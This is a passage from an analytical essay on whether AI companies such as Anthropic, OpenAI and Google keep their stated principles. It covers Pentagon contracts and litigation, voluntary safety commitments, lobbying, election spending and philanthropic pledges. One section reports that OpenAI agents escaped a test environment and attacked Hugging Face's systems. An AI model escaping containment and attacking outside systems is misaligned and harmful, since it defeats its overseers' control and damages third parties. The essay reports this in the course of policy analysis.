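| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a second designation, which rests on a different law |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
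| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the second designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The law behind the first designation defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found nothing in the record to support such a fear. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, and no one disputed the evidence that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei emailed him that "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public.

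The appeals court reached the opposite result on the other designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems endangered national security. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned several rulings of this kind since 2018.

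Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic was sincere, but Hegseth had accused it of hypocrisy in terms close to Niebuhr's. He wrote that the company had "cloaked" itself in "sanctimonious rhetoric" and that its true objective was a veto over military operations. In three months of private emails with the Pentagon that came out in the lawsuit, Amodei gave the same reasons as he did in public and treated the department's expertise with respect. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage rules.

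Emails to the other side in a negotiation are not very private, though, so a leaked message that Amodei sent to employees on 27 February is better evidence. In it he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and said that the government disliked Anthropic partly because it had held its red lines "with integrity". A week later he apologised for the tone and said the message did not reflect his considered views. The message repeats the public claim in a more self-righteous form, which is evidence that the claim was not a lie. It doesn't rule out self-deception, and a reader of Niebuhr might notice that Amodei, believing he had been virtuous, was quick to find fault with his rival.

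### OpenAI's agreement

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon for classified work hours after the government punished Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The first two were also Anthropic's. Yet the contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused.

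OpenAI reconciled the two by relying on existing rules. Under the contract, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it can decide how strict this restriction is. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, and that later changes would not loosen the restriction. The passage OpenAI published does give a date for one Pentagon directive, but cites it as requiring tests of autonomous weapons, not as forbidding them.

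OpenAI's better argument is that it can enforce its restrictions. It runs the models on its own cloud system, keeps control of the safety filters, and has staff with security clearance involved. Anthropic had only written restrictions to rely on, because it could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical means of stopping it. OpenAI could therefore claim, with some justification, that it offered stronger protection despite its weaker wording.

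The first version of the contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but did not clearly prohibit the purchase of commercial data, a practice Amodei had complained about two days earlier. OpenAI said it was confident that its models could not be used for mass surveillance, but on 2 March it published new language that prohibits the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. It added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cites a report from the next day that the parties had not yet formally signed the revision.

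By Nolan's account, the first deal led OpenAI employees to object, some customers to boycott ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee to resign. Altman apologised for the deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic", an unusually frank admission of the motive that critics had suspected. To its credit, OpenAI told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the label and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms. An opportunist might have said nothing and benefited from a competitor's absence, although OpenAI gave up little by speaking up, since it already had the contract.

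The revision also suggests that Anthropic's refusal did some good outside the company. The refusal drew attention to the gap in the law, and OpenAI then obtained a ban on exploiting it. But the Pentagon accepted that ban from OpenAI in March, so its quarrel with Anthropic can't have been only about surveillance. This fits well with Lin's explanation that the government wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised it.

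### Google's classified contract

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) describes the agreement as an amendment to an existing $200 million contract. Google has not published the terms, but Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* summarises press reports that Google has no veto over how the government uses the models and must adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Nolan that Google's contract lacks even the guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI's contract seemed to give. He also warned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine that guarantee.

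| Terms | Mass surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, which the Pentagon rejected | Prohibited for Americans | Prohibited | By contract only |
| OpenAI's, as revised in March | Deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans prohibited, including with purchased data | Prohibited where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | By contract, OpenAI's own filters and its cleared staff |
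| Google's, as reported | "Should not be used for" it domestically | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | No veto, and filters change at the government's request |

More than 600 Google employees had signed a letter against the deal by the day after the news broke. Tech Newsday's *Google signs Pentagon AI deal despite internal employee opposition* (2026) quotes them: "We want to see AI benefit humanity". They were holding Google to its own mission, which is how Elster thought a public principle could restrain the people who profess it. This time it didn't work, and Google told its staff that it was proud to work with the military. A DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that the company never clearly told employees it was negotiating, and that many of them still hadn't heard of the deal.

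### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The conflict test depends on what Anthropic expected to lose when it refused on 26 February. The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, which is little for a company that investors valued at $1.5 trillion nine months later. But Hegseth had also threatened to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and from the military's contractors, and nobody could know how far he would go.

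Anthropic told the court that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in fear or confusion, and that one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The company estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100%. The government did not rebut these figures, but they are forecasts by a company that needed to prove serious harm. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, assured customers on 5 March that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. Each statement suited its audience, but both can be true because the formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement.

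Much of the feared loss has not happened. Lin's injunction took effect within a month, and the government later pointed out in court that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts and that the company's value had risen. Several agencies also wanted access to Mythos, a powerful new Anthropic model, for cyber defence. But the September ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude, and Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute, whoever wins in court.

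The gains from refusing are harder to measure. Giving in would have damaged Anthropic's reputation for caution among customers and recruits. The boycott of ChatGPT shows that some users cared, and a few of them presumably moved to Claude. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the refusal evidently impressed people Anthropic would like to hire. Nobody has published an estimate of the sales or recruits Anthropic gained, and one would be hard to make because the company was growing fast for other reasons.

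OpenAI and Google, by contrast, each gained classified work and avoided a fight with the government. For OpenAI, this led to a boycott, a resignation and an apology, while Google has mainly lost trust among its employees. Their acceptance of the work is weaker evidence of greed than it would have been in January, because they had since seen what happened to a company that refused. Even a fairly principled company might give way to a threat of that size, and Google could reasonably argue that refusing carried serious legal and business risks.

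### Whether companies always choose the money

Anthropic's refusal is a serious problem for the view, held by many critics, that AI companies always choose income over principles when the two conflict. Anthropic gave up a customer it plainly wanted to keep. A week after the refusal, Amodei offered Claude to the military at "nominal cost" for the transition and said that Anthropic had "much more in common with the Department of War than we have differences". Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* calls this "corporate groveling". That may be fair, but Anthropic's objection is more likely to be sincere if it wanted the contract and still refused to sign than if it had never cared about the business.

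Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of sincerity than its six-week training delay, because Anthropic controlled the length of the delay, while the government would set the size of the penalty for refusing. A critic can answer that Anthropic was protecting its brand, which is worth more than any Pentagon contract. Elster's shrewd hypocrite would also make a modest sacrifice to be believed. But OpenAI's deal shows that Anthropic may have been able to protect its brand at less risk by announcing its red lines, accepting the "all lawful purposes" clause and relying on the lawyers, since many customers would never have read the contract.

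Anthropic may also have miscalculated. As Amodei pointed out publicly, the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security. He may have thought Hegseth was bluffing. If so, he expected to sacrifice less than he risked, and the refusal should have a lower likelihood ratio. But Anthropic kept refusing after the punishment began, when it could no longer believe the threat was empty.

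So "always" is wrong, unless a critic counts every gain in reputation as money, which makes the claim untestable. "Usually" is much easier to defend, since by Nolan's count OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted similar terms and only Anthropic refused.

### Who humanity includes

Anthropic's restriction on surveillance protects Americans but doesn't mention people in other countries, where about 96% of humanity lives. Amodei writes that AI could assemble a comprehensive picture "of any person's life", but he supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and Anthropic's military terms permitted some intelligence collection. A student in Lagos or Jakarta has as much reason as one in Ohio to dislike having such a picture assembled.

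There is a reasonable case for treating domestic surveillance differently from spying abroad. A government can arrest its own citizens and rig their elections, so domestic surveillance threatens democracy in a way that spying abroad mostly doesn't. Every large country also spies on others, and a rule against all foreign intelligence would have excluded Anthropic from national security work altogether. These arguments explain why a company might draw the line there, but they don't show that people in other countries benefit.

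Anthropic's argument also depends on the belief that American military strength is good for the world. Amodei opens his February statement by saying he strongly believes that America and other democracies need AI to protect themselves and to "defeat our autocratic adversaries". In March he wrote that all of Anthropic's future decisions would follow from a commitment it shared with the Pentagon to American security and the urgent use of AI across the government. Like the nations Niebuhr described, Amodei appeals both to his own country's interest and to universal values. He might be right that a world led by democracies is better for nearly everyone, as Niebuhr himself thought in 1940. But an American company with American customers can easily believe this, and the people best placed to dispute it have no say in the contract.

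Anthropic also leaves decisions about individual military operations to the government. It says it has never objected to one, and when an executive's question about an operation alarmed the Pentagon, Amodei confirmed that the company did not object to how the military had used Claude. The United States was fighting a war in Iran that spring. Deferring to elected leaders is a defensible rule for a supplier, but it means one government decides, for Anthropic's purposes, when harm to foreigners serves the long-term benefit of humanity.

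OpenAI's added clause likewise protects "U.S. persons and nationals", and Google's reported terms mention only domestic surveillance. Google's 2018 promise, by contrast, covered injury to "people" and surveillance that broke international norms, wherever the victims lived. Of the limits these three companies have set on military work, that promise came closest to matching a claim to serve humanity. Google removed it a year before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic.

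## Promises to governments, and lobbying

Google made its 2018 promise about weapons to the world in general, so nobody in particular could hold it to that promise. In July 2023 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and three other companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers before release, guard them against theft, and report publicly what the models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple the following July. The promises were voluntary, and the companies said they would keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. We can therefore check whether the companies kept their promises and how they acted when legislators tried to write those regulations.

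### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that follow the White House's wording, such as whether a company asks outsiders to attack its models and whether it has a programme to detect disloyal staff. A company got a point for each question if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 to show that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed about three-quarters of the time, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

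The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Meta with 67%. Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst at protecting their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, which a thief could copy in order to run the model. The average for this commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored nothing. (The researchers also give a figure of 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores they report.)

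A low score may only mean that a company didn't publish evidence of what it did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and describing security measures in detail helps attackers. Meta also gave away the weights of its main models at the time, so it had less to protect. High scores can mislead too. The companies did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%, partly because those that made no audio or images got full marks for a commitment that didn't apply to them. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its services prevents anyone from detecting child abuse there.

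All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also a form of advertising. None did enough to help citizens understand the technology, and half scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. This suggests that the companies kept their promises most reliably when that helped sell the product. OpenAI and Anthropic were exceptions in that they signed agreements letting a government institute test their models, and were the only two to test for every danger the White House had listed. Even so, we can't tell how much of this they would have done without any promise. It would help if companies reported what they changed because of a commitment, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

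The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest recent equivalent and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C or C+ (the index gives both), Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. OpenAI could get 83% from Wang's group and a C from the experts because Wang's group checked whether a company had taken the steps it promised, while the experts judged whether its practices were good enough.

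The index also covers a later promise, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when companies told governments that they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have done so. Mistral, a French AI company, and Z.ai, a Chinese one, also signed but had published nothing by June 2026, which is among the clearest broken promises on this subject. The four American companies kept their promise to publish, but the experts found that they had weakened or dropped pledges to pause when danger approached, as Anthropic did in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Keeping those pledges would cost the companies more than any other part of their frameworks.

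The graders have their own positions on policy. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and it gives companies credit for endorsing a call it organised to prohibit superintelligence. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a group that campaigned for the California bills on which the index assesses companies. A company that honestly thought those bills were bad would lose marks for opposing them. The index is therefore more useful as a record of each company's actions than as a judgment of them.

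### A fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023, about two weeks before the White House announcement, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It gave the team four years and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Computing power is AI companies' scarcest resource, and a chip running safety experiments can't train or run a product at the same time. The promise therefore created a conflict between OpenAI's mission and its interests that the company would face every week.

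OpenAI's promise was less generous than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it would have later. Most people who read the announcement probably remembered only "20%". Suppose OpenAI had 100 units that month and tripled its capacity every year. On the narrowest reading, the team would get 20 units spread over four years, or 5 a year. By July 2025, OpenAI would have 900 units, and the team's 5 would be less than 1% of them. I invented the growth rate, but OpenAI's capacity did grow very fast.

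The team lasted ten months. Its co-leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". A few days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which gave him an interest in the story, but he had complained before he had the new job. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and some may have shared his grievances.

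A group of senators then asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI answered that it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that it had always meant this to cover safety work across the whole company, not a single team. This doesn't fit well with the original announcement, in which OpenAI said the new work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safe.

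The later version would be more generous if "safety" had kept its meaning, but a company that counts its chatbot's filters as safety could reach 20% without doing any research on superintelligence. On the revision test, this is quiet reinterpretation because OpenAI presented a changed promise as the one it had made all along, even though it gave its answer openly. The original four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the literal promise, but nobody can know whether it has unless it publishes how much computing power it has used, and on what.

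The pledge also shows what each method of checking can find. Wang's group used only what companies chose to publish, so they could not have caught a company privately acting against its public statements. Reporters could, because people inside talked to them. Here the private-record test suggests that when researchers and products competed for computing power, the products usually got it. It doesn't show that OpenAI lied in July 2023, since its leaders may have meant the promise and then found other uses for the chips. *OpenAI Report Card* lists Superalignment as the first of the four safety teams that the company has dissolved.

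### Regulation in general and laws in particular

In May 2023 Sam Altman urged the Senate to license powerful AI models and require outside audits. A month later Time published a paper that OpenAI had privately sent to European officials in September 2022, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its leading language model, was not in itself high-risk, a label that would have brought strict duties. Readers who compare the paper with the testimony may conclude that OpenAI publicly asked for rules after privately resisting them.

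The two documents can be reconciled. GPT-3 was much weaker than the models Altman wanted to license, and OpenAI wrote the paper before ChatGPT existed. Supporting licences for future models and light duties for those already on sale is consistent, though also convenient. A fairer test is how companies responded to bills that would soon have bound them. The Future of Life Institute has collected their positions.

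| Law or proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, while in draft | Lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models | None recorded | Opposed calling such models high-risk | Lobbied for lighter duties and exemptions for open models |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Opposed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Asked the state to align with federal and global rules | Endorsed | Opposed through an industry group | No public stance |
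| Federal pre-emption of state laws (2025) | Supported | Opposed | Called for federal leadership | Supported |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Its industry group opposed | Its industry group opposed |

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Anthropic sent State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, a list of changes it wanted. For example, it thought the state should mainly punish companies for causing harm, not for breaking detailed rules before any harm occurred. Wiener accepted many of the changes, and Dario Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

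OpenAI opposed the bill even after these amendments. It argued mainly that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would slow innovation. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of its provisions.

A company that objects to a bill's details can say what it would change, and should support the bill once it gets most of those changes. If it objects to being bound at all, we would expect it to keep raising new objections, or to prefer a legislature that isn't about to act. By this standard, Anthropic objected to details. But details can matter a great deal, and the power to act before a disaster was a large part of what would have bound companies. A company can weaken a bill through reasonable-sounding amendments and then take credit for supporting what is left.

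OpenAI's preference for federal rules is harder to classify. Fifty different state laws would be a nuisance, and dangerous AI doesn't stop at state borders. If this was OpenAI's main concern, we would expect it to want a strong federal law. But in 2025 Altman told Congress that requiring government approval for AI models would be "disastrous" for American leadership, though he had recommended a very similar requirement two years earlier. He may legitimately have changed his mind, but his new position suited a company that by then had much more to lose from delay.

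Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, raises the same difficulty. A 2025 proposal in Congress would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years and put almost nothing in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Someone can sincerely want one national rule, but supporting the abolition of state rules before a national one exists has the same practical effect as wanting no rules. Anthropic also says that the federal government is best placed to regulate frontier AI, but it opposed pre-emption and endorsed SB 53, arguing that the technology was moving too fast to wait for federal action.

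SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires less than SB 1047 would have. The largest developers must publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI's exact position on the bill is unclear. The index records no public stance by the company, but its summary of the experts' comments describes OpenAI as opposed. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI didn't ask him to veto the bill but warned against adding state requirements to federal and international ones.

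Google's leaders sound different from its lobbyists. Demis Hassabis has compared the risks of AI to climate change and warned against responding as slowly. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, has said that AI "can and should be regulated". Google itself opposed SB 1047, and industry groups to which it belongs opposed SB 53 and SB 315. The index's experts call this a gap between rhetoric and conduct. Nils Brunsson's account of organisations fits this gap well, because Hassabis runs a laboratory and other people at Google run its lobbying. Hassabis and the lobbyists may both be sincere, but outsiders would be wrong to take his statements as Google's policy.

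Lobbying through an industry group also makes a company's position harder to determine. A member can benefit from the group's opposition without signing anything, or it may have argued against that opposition and lost. Google could remove the doubt by saying publicly when it disagrees with the group.

Meta has been at least as hostile to regulation, and it declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the other three companies signed. Its approach may be worse for safety than Google's, but it is harder to call Meta a hypocrite on this subject, because for years its leaders said that fears of AI catastrophe were exaggerated, and it lobbied accordingly.

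### Money in the 2026 elections

The disagreement over state laws spread to elections for Congress and state legislatures. In 2025, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz founded Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is an American political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It had raised more than $125 million by the spring of 2026. By May it had spent almost $16 million, through two subsidiaries, on candidates from both parties who favour a single national framework. It campaigns against "burdensome regulation", which it says includes mandatory safety tests before release and rules on liability.

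Three years earlier, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test its models before release until regulations took over. Its president, Brockman, was now paying to prevent such regulations. He might answer that testing is sensible but a law requiring it would be clumsy, as many people think about many good practices. But without one, the company decides how much testing is enough and can stop whenever it likes.

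OpenAI says that it doesn't directly fund any super PAC. The distinction between the company's money and Brockman's own matters legally, and he has a right to his own politics. But it matters less when judging OpenAI's leadership, because he helps run the company and most of his fortune comes from it.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. Meta set up its own groups for state elections and gave them tens of millions of dollars. Leading the Future at first had far more money than its opponents. In mid-October, however, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it had received no new donations in the previous quarter. By then, groups that favour AI safety rules had become a major source of campaign money. Hashim and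 Irwin wrote that Leading the Future faced an electorate that wanted AI regulated.

Anthropic's donation was a small sacrifice, equal to about four hours of revenue at the rate the company earned over the first nine months of 2026. Under the same-standard test, anyone who thinks Brockman's money corrupts politics has to explain why Anthropic's doesn't. The two sides want different laws, and one may well be right, but each is paying to help choose the legislators who will regulate it. Critics of AI companies also have rich donors.

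### OpenAI asks California for stricter rules

In 2026 OpenAI began to support the kind of rule it had opposed. In July a swarm of its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI then wrote to Newsom asking him to strengthen SB 53 by requiring independent audits and controls for shutting models down. SB 1047 had contained both requirements two years earlier.

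Damage control is an obvious explanation. California's attorney general was investigating the incident, so OpenAI stood to gain from looking responsible. It may also have expected a stricter law anyway and wanted to help write it. The critics add that OpenAI's reforms were still voluntary.

The timing doesn't entirely fit this explanation. OpenAI had begun to change its position before the embarrassment of the attack on Hugging Face. By early June it had endorsed Illinois SB 315, which requires independent audits, though the index's experts also criticised it for reversing itself on Illinois legislation within a month. OpenAI may have learned something from more powerful models, or it may have decided that similar laws in several states would be easier to live with than different ones. It called the Illinois bill a step towards a "common baseline".

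OpenAI could make the sincere explanation more believable by saying why the audits it opposed in 2024 are justified now. It could also accept the same audits before any law requires them.

### Good rules that hurt competitors

Bruce Yandle, an American economist, observed in 1983 that two groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought drinking on Sunday was wrong, and bootleggers profited when the legal shops closed. The merits of the law didn't depend on which group supported it. At an AI company, unlike in Yandle's example, the same person can support a law both because they think it is right and because they would profit from it.

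Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, argues that large AI companies exaggerate the danger of extinction to get rules that would shut out smaller competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Both men have a stake in the dispute. Mistral is one of the smaller competitors and came last in the safety index, while Sacks is a technology investor who worked for an administration that was trying to stop state regulation.

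They still have a point about which companies find rules easy to follow. Wang and colleagues gave the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, an average score of 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. If the White House commitments had become law as written, the leading developers would have had the least to change.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 shows how concern for safety and competitive interest can combine. The company already published a safety framework, so the law required little change from it and made its rivals publish frameworks too. A company that cared only about safety would have endorsed the bill, and so might one that cared only about its competitive position, so the endorsement is weak evidence of motive. However, the law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it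 gives Anthropic little protection against start-ups. The rivals it binds are mostly richer than Anthropic was at the time and could easily afford to comply.

A company's support for a rule would be better evidence if the rule hurt that company more than it hurt competitors. OpenAI's request for shutdown controls partly meets this standard, because its own agents had just escaped. Anthropic's support for a rule that limited whichever company was ahead would also partly meet it, if Anthropic were ahead at the time. If a company supports only rules it already satisfies, legislators should still listen to its arguments, but they should ask someone else what is missing.

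### Whether financial interest always wins

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares the three leading AI companies to see whether their different legal forms affect what they do. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published the paper in November 2026. Anthropic, for example, combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. Lévesque concludes that all three companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest".

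Lévesque's introduction gives evidence of financial pressure on the companies. AI is so expensive that they have to keep raising money, and Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That is a good reason to expect a company to listen to its investors, but it doesn't show that the company will always do what they want. Lévesque herself writes that it is "unclear" whether any of the companies has the right incentives to put its mission first, so we need to look at the decisions one by one.

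Lévesque's claim about "all" companies and "any" tension fails if there is one clear exception. The best candidate is Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, which risked billions of dollars in revenue. Lévesque could reply that the refusal protected Anthropic's brand, but counting reputation as money would make her conclusion untestable. Anthropic's record on legislation is weaker evidence against her claim, because its positions there cost it much less.

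The comparison also can't isolate the effect of legal form, because the three companies differ in their founders, age, size and customers. Their conduct differs too. In the safety index, Anthropic gets a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. We would expect this order if an unusual legal form helped, but also if founders who worry about profit choose such forms and would have behaved much the same without them.

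In *Coming Soon*, an announcement of her study, Lévesque (2026) puts part of the conclusion more cautiously, writing that corporate structure alone does not force AI companies to live up to their missions. OpenAI's restructuring supports this version well, since its charitable form made a difference only because two attorneys general could enforce it.

Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the missions further, because public shareholders will press for profit. She adds that a listing also helps critics, because they can buy shares and propose resolutions, and because securities law requires a listed company to disclose more and not to mislead investors. But companies that signed the Business Roundtable's statement opposed every shareholder proposal to carry it out. Securities law also protects only investors, who have no loss to sue over if an AI company breaks a promise to humanity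 and its share price rises.

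## Sharing the money and sharing control

A stock market listing gives investors new rights against an AI company but gives nothing to people who own no shares. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to share the proceeds with everyone else, as Niebuhr would have expected. He argued in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* that philanthropy mixes real pity with a display of power, which is why powerful people are more willing to be generous than to grant justice. Power is the source of privilege, so a group can usually replace money it gives away, but may lose both money and power if it gives away power.

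Applied to AI companies, Niebuhr's account predicts that they will promise humanity a share of the money before they give any outsider a say, and that they will treat insiders who object as disloyal. But a sincere company might also share money first, because it thinks that anyone who took control would be less careful. The order alone is weak evidence of hypocrisy. It is more useful to ask whether a company can take back the money it shares, and whether it keeps control even when a competent outsider is available.

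### What the companies have promised to give

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, is now the largest American charity by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's latest tax filing. At the end of 2025 the foundation held about $140.2 billion in shares and rights to a further $26.8 billion. It started the year with about $14 million on hand.

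The foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, or one dollar for every $4,000 it owned at the end of the year. This comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation received its stake only in October and can't easily sell shares in a private company. Its giving has since grown quickly. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, the foundation approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months to December 2026 and has paid out hundreds of millions. In October 2025 it also committed $25 billion to health and protection against AI risks, but it set no deadline, and at $1 billion a year the commitment would take 25 years to fulfill.

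American private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their assets each year. For a foundation with $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, so it has no such duty.

Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company has contributed 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, and that its board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a baseline. About half of the staff also take part in a share-donation programme, and Anthropic matches their pledges by up to three to one. The technology news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged $23 billion and that the company would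 add $53 billion.

Anthropic's seven founders have made the largest promise. They have each pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, which would be worth $112 billion in total at the offering price. They would keep about $4 billion each on average, so giving the rest away would hardly affect how they live. But few people that rich have promised so much, and a founder who cared only about money would have no obvious reason to.

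| Promise | Approximate value | Who can still change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | The foundation owns the shares and must use them for charity, but chooses when and how |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion in late November 2026 | Anthropic wholly owns the fund and has announced no timetable for payments |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match | $76 billion at $95 a share | The plan's written terms govern the match; donated shares may sit for years in funds with no payout deadline |
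| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion at the offering price | Each founder, at any time |

OpenAI's promise is the most secure because a charity already owns the shares. The pledges by Anthropic's founders are the least secure because they aren't legally binding. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, so it is too early to blame them for not having paid.

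Anthropic has moved its fund's shares into a company it owns, so the public's claim to them depends on rules Anthropic has not yet published. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted in October that Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or who would receive the money. Anthropic has promised more details in the coming months.

None of these arrangements gives any member of the public a right to be paid. The donors decide who gets the money, how much and when, which is the display of power that Niebuhr saw in philanthropy. Fortune (2026) reported that an advisory board that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta urged OpenAI to consult communities extensively about how AI affects them as it planned its grants. Consultation would let those communities express their views but would not give them a vote on the grants.

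### What "all of humanity" would require

Suppose AI makes some people $100 richer in total and others $40 poorer. Humanity as a whole gains $60, which an economist could reasonably call a benefit. But this would not benefit all of humanity unless the people who lost money received at least $40. OpenAI seems to promise this stronger result, since its mission refers to "all of humanity". Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise to benefit "humanity", which could mean only that the gains exceed the losses.

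On the stronger reading, the companies would have to find the people who lose from AI and compensate them, wherever they live. The four promises in the table add up to roughly $430 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $50 to each person alive. That money could do a lot of good if it went to the poorest people or to medical research, but it would not replace the income of a translator in Manila or a call-centre worker in Nairobi who lost a job to AI.

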